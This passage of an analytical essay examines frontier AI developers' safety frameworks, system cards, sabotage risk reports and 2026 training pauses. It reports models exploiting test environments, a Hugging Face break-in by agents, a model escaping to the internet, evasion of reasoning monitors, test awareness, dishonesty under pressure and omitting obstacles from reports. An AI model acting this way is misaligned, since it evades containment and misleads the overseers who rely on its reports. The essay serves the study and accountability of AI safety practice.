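| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
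| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. They objected most to clauses that let a developer relax its rules when rivals do not apply similar ones. If every company has such a clause, one careless developer can let all the others lower their standards. One reviewer blamed Anthropic in particular, saying its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The timing makes this hard to accept, because OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite.

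The grades deserve less weight than the finding about pauses. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several of the panel's members share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises open models, whose customers can build in their own controls. The grading sheets also list xAI's framework of August 2025, although the company had published a newer one in December. But anyone can check what happened to the pause pledges by reading the frameworks, without relying on the panel.

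### Hollowing out, learning or both

Stelling and colleagues accept that some changes may reflect learning, and they cite Anthropic's public explanation of version 3.0 as a better way to revise a framework. Anthropic explained what was wrong with its old commitments and responded by separating its own goals from its recommendations for the industry. But a company that is learning should also tighten some commitments, and only four existing commitments became stronger. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision is a better example of a company tightening commitments as it learns.

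Other changes look much more like weakening. Google DeepMind did not explain why "historical rates" was a better standard than its earlier example, and xAI replaced a number with a general procedure that gives outsiders less information. Anthropic said nothing about its list of capabilities, so outsiders cannot tell what the company had learned. The developers may have had good internal reasons for any of these changes, but they gave outsiders no way to know that.

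Revisions have strengthened safety frameworks in some ways and weakened them in others, and some revisions have done both. In Anthropic's case, most of the notable additions require the company to report, explain or consult, while the most serious losses concern what it must do when a model is dangerous. Outsiders are now entitled to expect more information about risk from Anthropic than in 2025, but they have less reason to expect that a finding of danger will stop a release. This fits the critics' prediction that promises to stop would be dropped first, but it counts against the broader idea that competition makes companies cut everything they do for outsiders.

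## Whether system cards stay complete and on time

Many of the promises Anthropic has added to its safety framework concern reporting, and the best-known report is the system card. Anthropic and OpenAI kept publishing cards at or very near launch through 2026, even with many releases, and included unflattering findings. Google has sometimes released a model first and published its evidence later. It is less clear that outsiders can check more than they could in 2025, because a longer card doesn't necessarily make any one claim easier to verify.

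### The late and missing reports of 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It had promised at the Seoul summit to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. On 2 April, when Fortune (2025) asked about the card, a spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google also told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental, although the public could already use the model.

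Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. In it, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once for each family of models, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. The evidence most relevant to catastrophic risk would therefore follow a schedule independent of the launch.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same month and never published a system card for it, telling TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That claim was defensible, since OpenAI had more capable models by then, but the company advertised GPT-4.1 as clearly better at coding than GPT-4o, which did have a card.

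xAI was slower than Google. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. That is the date of its last update, so the delay was at most about six weeks.

The cards that did appear differed greatly in what they covered. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared what seven companies had reported about their tests for dangerous capabilities. For biological and chemical risks, Anthropic had described more than ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4 in great detail and compared the results with those of humans and other AI models. Google had given moderate detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek had reported nothing for R1.

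### Who publishes now, and when

The table covers one main model from each of five companies. Google and xAI have newer models than the ones listed, so their rows show how the companies reported at the time. UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models.

| Model | Released | Report published | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | By 11 November 2026 | One card, with sections on tests by METR and UK AISI. The card for Fable 5.1 had 212 pages |
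| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | One card, with a section on tests by UK AISI. The card for GPT-6 Astra had more than 70 pages |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 19 February 2026 | February 2026 | A model card. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a short card, a safety report and a note on methods |
| Meta, Muse Spark | By June 2026 | By June 2026 | One long report with appendices and outside evaluations |
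| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | By 20 August 2025 | A model card |

Anthropic and OpenAI show little sign of publishing system cards later than they used to. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) some weeks before it planned to make the models generally available, so outsiders could read about the models before most customers could use them. OpenAI deserves limited credit for this, because the US government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners.

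OpenAI also issues cards for fairly small changes. In October 2026 it published one for an update to two of its lesser models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), though it could easily have skipped the card to save work. The card has sections on jailbreaks, teenage users and deception.

Companies may still revise a system card after publishing it on launch day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated 9 June, and two days later the company corrected several figures that had the wrong model name. OpenAI made larger changes to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which it published on 3 September. Within three weeks it had removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers, corrected health scores affected by a misconfigured test, and said more about the limits of its alignment results. Both companies list these corrections, which helps anyone who returns to the card,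 but journalists and customers who read it on the first day probably won't return to it.

### The Deep Think episode

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its safety framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

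According to Gallagher, Google first told The Midas Project that the old evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It then said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the model's predecessor.

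The inference is plausible but unproven, because a mode can score much higher on the same underlying model if it uses more computing power on each answer. Google's first reply is weak either way, because the promise in its framework depended on how much performance had improved, and a score that more than doubles is surely a material increase. Google had also published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* on 1 August 2025, so it evidently thought then that a reasoning mode could need its own report.

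Google's second reply may mean the company kept its promise. The clause Gallagher quotes is about conducting evaluations, and Google says it conducted them. If so, testing continued while publication lapsed, as we would expect if testing is useful to engineers and publication mainly serves outsiders. But the lapse lasted only a week and ended without any regulator stepping in.

In all three cases, the company's own label for the release explained why no report was due yet: Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and Deep Think was a mode of an existing model. A developer that decides which of its models are "frontier models" can keep a perfect record of publishing cards for them, so a fair count has to start from what the public could use.

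### Why length is a poor measure

The Claude 4 system card in May 2025 was 124 pages long. By June 2026 the Fable 5 card had reached 319 pages, according to the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The reviewer, who reads every major card, wrote that at some point "you have to say 'okay sure'" and skip things. The Fable 5.1 card in September was a third shorter.

Anthropic's reporting had probably not lost substance. The company had published a Risk Report in August with more than sixty pages on the argument about misalignment alone, and in the new card it could explain what had changed since then. Google also spreads its evidence over several documents. Its *Frontier Safety* page describes the model cards as summaries and directs readers to safety reports for the full results, so counting only the cards' pages would underestimate what Google publishes.

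Page counts also mix very different material. Of the 212 pages in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, 40 describe how well the model performs at tasks such as coding and office work. Another 27 concern the model's welfare, and 31 cover the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which address weapons, automated AI research and catastrophic misalignment. The card ends with a long list of websites that Anthropic blocked so that the model could not look up the answers to one exam.

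Readers would need more than a long system card to check OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of OpenAI's evidence is a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

To judge that result, a reader would need to know the number of flags for each model, since a fall from 1,000 to 500 means something different from a fall from four to two. The reader would also need to know what counted as serious, how OpenAI chose the tasks, and whether the models could tell that they were in a simulation. OpenAI devotes about five pages of the card to the method. A written description can answer such questions, but readers can't use it to repeat the test because the tasks come from inside the company.

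The amount of misbehaviour that went unflagged is the hardest thing to establish. In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. As a hypothetical example, if each model misbehaves in 200 tasks and the monitor catches 90% of Sol's cases but only 45% of Astra's, Sol gets 180 flags and Astra gets 90, even though they misbehave equally often.

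This is not the most likely explanation, because OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned and found the evasion mostly when it had instructed the model to evade. But a reader cannot rule it out from the headline figure. An outside evaluator could test it by reading a random sample of the unflagged tasks, which would be more useful to a sceptic than another fifty pages. Where the card gives the result, the company now adds that the models' awareness of being tested limits what the evaluations show. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) of the same launch, which more people probably read, gives the result without that caveat.

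Sometimes a system card reports plenty of figures but doesn't say what result would cross a risk threshold. For the Fable 5.2 card, Anthropic had teams of experts work on difficult biology problems with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No team has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what number would have changed it. Unless a company states that number before the test, readers who see a score rise can't tell how close the model is to the threshold.

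Samadi (2026) reached a similar view in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* after comparing eight reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Samadi thinks a good report lets an outsider trace the steps from a tested ability to a threshold, then to the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision to release. Meta's report on Muse Spark does well on this measure. Meta judged that the model's abilities in chemistry and biology probably put it in a high-risk category before safeguards, and explained why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. Samadi also warns that such a comprehensive report can make readers confident before they understand its limits.

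### How much outsiders contribute

Naming an outside tester makes a system card more credible, but outside work is a small part of what the card reports. Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card gives UK AISI's alignment tests about two pages and its work on monitoring about one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gets less than a page. A short section can still contain an important finding, and the evaluators may publish more elsewhere. But a reader who sees three respected names in the table of contents may overestimate how much of the evidence they checked.

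The outside work has produced results a company would not have chosen. Anthropic reports that an external partner saw the Fable 5.1 model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to access. The company rated the incident low in severity and included it "for transparency".

The companies also report bad news from their own tests. Anthropic disclosed that the same model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, and showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for plainly reporting a decline in resistance to jailbreaks. These admissions are the best evidence that the cards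 are still informative, since an uninformative card would presumably contain mostly good news.

### Comparing one year with the next

Even when a company is candid, its system cards are of limited use for spotting trends. OpenAI warns that readers generally should not compare scores in the GPT-6 Astra card with those in earlier cards, because its policies, test questions and grading methods keep changing. It also dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack the model, because recent models got nearly everything right. Retiring an easy test is sensible, and OpenAI does rerun some older models on the new tests. But outsiders have to rely on the company's choice of comparisons, and they can't easily tell when the company drops a test for a worse reason.

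The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the same difficulty. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about the data, labour and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The average score was 37 for ten companies in October 2023 and 58 for fourteen in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025.

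Greater secrecy may not fully explain why companies scored much lower in 2025. The researchers had also revised their questions, adding ones about how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. Suppose a company met 60 of the old indicators. If the researchers replace 30 of those with harder ones and the company meets six of the replacements, its score drops to 36 even though it discloses everything it did before. The mix of companies also changed. The third edition was the first to include xAI, which tied with the image company Midjourney for the lowest score, 14.

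The researchers concluded that transparency had declined, and they may be right. IBM scored 95 on the revised questions, so it was possible to do well on them. A fairer test of decline would score the same companies in both years on only the indicators that stayed the same. Even that would reveal little about system cards, because so much of the index concerns training data and computing power that a company could describe its bioweapons tests very well and still score badly.

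### Why companies write so much

California and the European Union now require some of this reporting, but Anthropic published its 124-page system card for Claude 4 before either set of rules took effect, and no law requires 27 pages on a model's welfare. The companies must have reasons besides legal requirements for writing system cards.

Demand from customers can't explain much of the difference in length between companies' system cards, because Google sells to businesses on an enormous scale and has published only short ones. Customers do have some use for the detail. A business that lets an AI agent read its email will want to know how often prompt injection succeeds, and both Anthropic and OpenAI give figures. The 40 pages on Fable 5.1's performance also serve as advertising.

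Prestige and recruitment fit the content of the cards better. OpenAI spends nearly 30 pages of the GPT-6 Astra card on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, and much of this could be a research paper. Publishing it shows potential recruits that the company takes the problem seriously, and it lets the company's researchers display their work. Google's researchers want recognition too, but Google puts more of its detail into technical reports, which it compares to academic papers. Prestige may therefore better explain where a company publishes its research than how much it discloses.

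A third motive is to keep a record for the company's own use. Staff who are deciding whether to release a model need the results in one place, and once those are written up, publishing an edited version takes little extra work. This would help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI can produce a card by launch day. A company that starts writing only after the decision will tend to be late, as Google was in April 2025. An internal record doesn't have to be public, though, so this motive explains why cards are on time better than it explains why companies publish them.

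Meta's record is hard to reconcile with any of the three explanations. It released Llama 4, its main model of 2025, with a model card but no separate safety report. Within about a year, it produced one of the most detailed reports in the industry for Muse Spark. Its need for customers, recruits and internal records is unlikely to have changed that much. Meta did adopt a new safety framework between the two releases, and new laws and its rivals' example may also have contributed to the change.

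Mowshowitz suggests another motive when he remarks in passing that many things have to be in a system card "in case something goes wrong". A company facing a lawsuit or angry legislators would want to show that it tested for the problem and disclosed the result. This would explain why so much of each card is predictable and why cards rarely drop a topic once they have covered it. This motive gives companies a strong reason to keep adding sections, but much less reason to say in advance what result would stop a release, since that commitment could later be used against them.

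## Whether risk findings stay honest when they are costly

Safety frameworks contain some rules that say which test results would stop a release, and models have begun to trigger them. Without such rules, outsiders cannot catch a company ignoring such a result. A company with an unwelcome result can read the rule so narrowly that it no longer applies, change how it measures the risk, or follow the rule and accept the consequences. Frontier developers did all three between August 2025 and December 2026, and OpenAI did each at least once.

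### Rules read narrowly

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model at the time and the first it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the company's Preparedness Framework this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself acting in ways nobody asked for. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

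OpenAI argued in its defence that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

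OpenAI's reading of the wording, even if correct, lets a company delay a safeguard for as long as it has no test for the ability that the safeguard depends on. In biology, OpenAI had done the opposite, treating a model as over the threshold because it could not rule out that the model was.

Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The break-in illustrates why people would want misalignment safeguards on a model that is good at hacking. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for these evaluations, so the break-in doesn't show that the narrow reading in February did harm.

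xAI's rule contained a number, which left less room for interpretation. Under its framework of August 2025, the company could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will say things it believes to be false when pressed. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with coding agents, since they act on a computer as well as talk. A programmer who asks an agent whether the tests passed also needs a truthful answer.

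xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it makes sense in context only as a rate of dishonesty, one point under the limit. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about three points in either direction, so a 49% result says little about which side of the line a model is really on. A near miss is not evidence that xAI adjusted the model or the test to get it through. But a company that treats such a limit as a target has no reason to aim for 20%. The limit did not stop the first release either, and xAI has since dropped it.

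### When models pass every test

A test is saturated when models pass all or nearly all of it. Suppose a developer has 20 research tasks. If one model completes five and the next completes 12, the developer can see how fast the ability is growing. Once a model completes all 20, the developer knows only that its ability is at least as great as the hardest task requires. Developers designed many dangerous-capability evaluations to rule out a danger, so they lose that evidence of safety when a model passes. But passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because real research is harder than the test. The developer can act as though the model were dangerous, build harder tests, or rely on another kind of evidence.

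Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, because most of the tests of autonomy were already saturated, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report judged that the model was far from being able to fully automate the work in any key field and rated the risk "very low". It also said that Anthropic hoped to develop new methods, especially as the current ones saturated.

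METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. If one in ten comparable employees thought the model could do the work, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. With 15 answers the figure rises only to 21%, so the mistake has little effect on the result, but it raises doubts about how carefully Anthropic checked its main piece of evidence.

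METR also thought the argument overlooked a danger that comes before full automation. A model that cannot replace researchers might still speed up AI research substantially. This gap is serious because Anthropic's current commitments to delay also cover models that dramatically accelerate research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field persuaded it. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, though its evidence was inadequate. That offers some reassurance about this model, but less about whether Anthropic would notice a truly dangerous one, since a survey this weak might have produced the same result for a stronger model.

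A new testing method can also produce a finding that is less convenient for the developer. Astra, the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first model to reach "Critical", the top level in its framework.

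OpenAI's replacement evidence was better than Anthropic's because a specialist can check whether an exploit works. Anthropic relied on a survey of its own employees' opinions, and a positive answer would have burdened the company. Karnofsky's account of the pressure he felt under Anthropic's old policy is a good reason not to rely on such opinions alone.

Developers can also weaken a testing method by giving testers less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is plausible for standardised tests, but less so for experts looking for something unexpected.

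Astra's dates give a rough idea of the pace since then. OpenAI first said on 7 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, that the model might be at the Critical level. It released Astra, its most dangerous model to date, to customers on 3 September. That left 27 days to confirm the finding, strengthen the safeguards and test them, though some of the work had begun earlier and OpenAI may have used far more people and computing power than it did for GPT-4.

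### How a safety case works

In a safety case, the developer starts with a claim it wants others to accept, such as that a model poses little risk of sabotage. It then argues that this claim follows from smaller ones and provides evidence for each. A reviewer can then reject one step without disputing the whole.

Anthropic's first report on sabotage, from the summer of 2025, had this structure, although the company did not present it as a formal safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* describes the exercise as practice for obligations that the company's policy might later contain. A simplified version looks like this:

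| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Claude Opus 4 poses a very low risk of sabotage that contributes to a catastrophe |
| Argument | It is unreliable at long, complex tasks; it cannot reliably hide its reasoning while doing them; it is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals |
| Evidence | Capability tests, an alignment audit, trials with deliberately misaligned models, and observed behaviour in use |

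Anthropic examined nine routes to disaster, including hidden weaknesses in code and poisoned training data for future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the main claim but disputed several steps in the argument. Anthropic had treated Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that it could not carry out a complicated plan. METR thought this was barely evidence, since a model might be easy to trick and still be very capable. It also thought Opus 4 could be reasoning towards bad ends "instinctively", without writing down anything Anthropic's tests would detect.

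The review improved the argument. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR also saw unredacted material, interviewed employees and judged that the public redactions were justified. It could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on, so readers have to trust METR's judgment that the answers were satisfactory.

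METR also asked Anthropic to identify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence had come out differently. Unless a company does this, it can lose one piece of supporting evidence after another and keep the same conclusion.

Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible stayed the same from 2025 to 2026, though it lost some of its support. In 2025, Anthropic's first argument was that Opus 4 often made errors on tasks lasting more than tens of minutes. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 could do long software tasks to a high standard. Anthropic now began with its experience of earlier models and its assessment of the model's alignment, and put limited abilities last. The case had come to rely less on the model's limited abilities and more on its lack of inclination to sabotage, which is harder to test in a model that may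 know it is being tested.

When METR reviewed a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, its main objection was also that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It again agreed with the conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

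Evidence from public use helps a reviewer who writes after the release, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model. METR also relied on such evidence in its review of the automated research section. Waiting to see whether anything goes wrong becomes a worse way to learn about a model's risks as models become more dangerous.

### The Nimrod aircraft

In September 2006 a British Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. People had treated the aircraft's uneventful record as proof that it was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated at the government's request and found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

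The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems presented its part as complete although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The ministry's team and QinetiQ failed to catch this.

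In the Nimrod case, an extreme example of hollowing out, an outsider had signed off the document but few people had used it to look for danger. Anthropic's reports compare well with it, since Anthropic published METR's criticisms and revised its arguments in response. But METR had a lot of access and no part in writing the reports, and neither condition is guaranteed. In his review of *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

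### From meeting a standard to stating the risk

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", because the old name encouraged people to set out to prove that a system was safe. Anthropic's move from showing that it met a standard to describing the level of risk follows similar reasoning. Its evidence on biological weapons had become ambiguous, and under a pass-or-fail standard it would have had to argue for more certainty than it had.

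In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A company that had to prove it met a safety standard would have a reason to leave out the uncertainty. Anthropic also assessed both how much its own models added to existing risk and what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices, so it could not make its contribution look small simply by pointing to rivals.

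The drawback is that "substantial uncertainty" no longer triggers any particular response, whereas under the old policy it meant stronger protections. In the new report, Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. It did not say what level of risk would have changed that conclusion. Without such a threshold, a company can accurately describe a growing danger for several years and conclude each time that the benefits are greater.

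Candour also has limits when a company chooses what to disclose. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admits that although the company's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

No frontier developer appears to have published a complete safety case for a model in 2026. Anthropic's sabotage reports come closest, but they are redacted and cover only one type of risk. OpenAI published many test results for Astra and stated that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it published less of the argument connecting the results to that claim.

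### OpenAI's pauses

News coverage tended to merge several decisions that OpenAI made in the summer of 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had "paused frontier training efforts". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, described a narrower pause. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs continued.

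The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI also stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not previously covered all training and testing in which models used tools.

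OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a separate decision about Astra on 7 August. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level and was pausing any internal work with the model that did not meet its new security controls. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* clearly mattered this time, because it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also attributed the slowdown to this rule. Constantin thought this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

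The framework explains the pause in training much less well. Astra was not involved in the break-in, and OpenAI said the situation called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Leaders evidently decided the written rules were not enough. They also had discretion over Astra, because the framework lets them reject recommendations from the company's internal safety group.

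OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from these decisions and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. But the interruption was short. The large run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the public announcement, and the company released Astra the following week.

Outsiders could not easily judge whether the safeguards were ready by then. OpenAI's most striking evidence came from tests designed to elicit attacks on nearby systems when models could not solve a task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it is less convincing because readers cannot be sure that Astra did not recognise that it was being tested, especially since the tests closely resembled an incident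 that had been in the news.

Some people also doubted the reason for the pause. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that some online commenters asked what evidence the public would ever see that the work was complete. Others suspected marketing, or thought "safety" might become a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly. The article added that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's revenue growth. Outsiders cannot easily disprove these suspicions, but OpenAI's account fits the order of events, and admitting that its monitoring had gaps was not good publicity.

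The problem recurred within weeks. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge, stated that OpenAI had halted all training, evaluation and tool use with its top models from 20 September, after a model escaped its test environment and reached the internet. If the summary is accurate, this pause was broader than the August pause, and an incident prompted it, as in July.

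### Anthropic's delays

In August Anthropic saw no need to follow OpenAI in pausing. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. On 30 November Amodei announced delays of his own.

Reports of the announcement differed about what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a release. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company had postponed training. Amodei's quotes in these articles support the second version. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to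 January. It had also recently held back the general release of some models and limited employees' use of another, but Amodei did not say how long those delays were.

The table shows each company's stated reason and whether a written rule required the decision. The last column involves some interpretation.

| Decision | Stated reason | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | Hugging Face break-in; time to improve security and monitoring | Apparently not |
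| OpenAI pauses Astra work below its new security standard | It could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Yes, though leaders had some discretion |
| OpenAI holds its largest training run until 28 August | It wanted stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Mostly leadership's judgement |
| Anthropic holds back the general release of some models | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough | Possibly in part |
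| Anthropic limits internal use of a frontier model | More testing, monitoring and controls | Unclear |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment; no specific incident | Apparently not |

Anthropic delayed the releases after staff found that the classifiers fell short. This is the closest it came to accepting a setback because of an unwelcome result. Its policy promises to maintain existing protections against weapons misuse, so the policy may have contributed to the delays. But Amodei said that the classifiers had not reached the standard "that we believe more capable models require", which sounds more like a judgement about the next models than a fixed requirement.

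Anthropic chose to delay training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he wants. He did not say that Anthropic had a significant lead and therefore had to delay under its scaling policy. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), said that events over the previous few months had convinced him that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. The delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the reason seems to be that its leaders had changed their minds.

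Anthropic's delay counts against the expectation that competition would rule out any unilateral delay, and gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without a binding promise. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier in the year. It also said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. These are substantial sacrifices for a company in a close race, though only Anthropic knows whether it could have started training in November without difficulty.

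The delay is a limited test of honesty, because Anthropic could explain it without disclosing a dangerous finding. Circumstances also favoured a delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier, and customers could keep using the current models. The company was also under pressure from former allies. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the debut, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab.

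Critics thought six weeks was far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not say what evidence would persuade the company.

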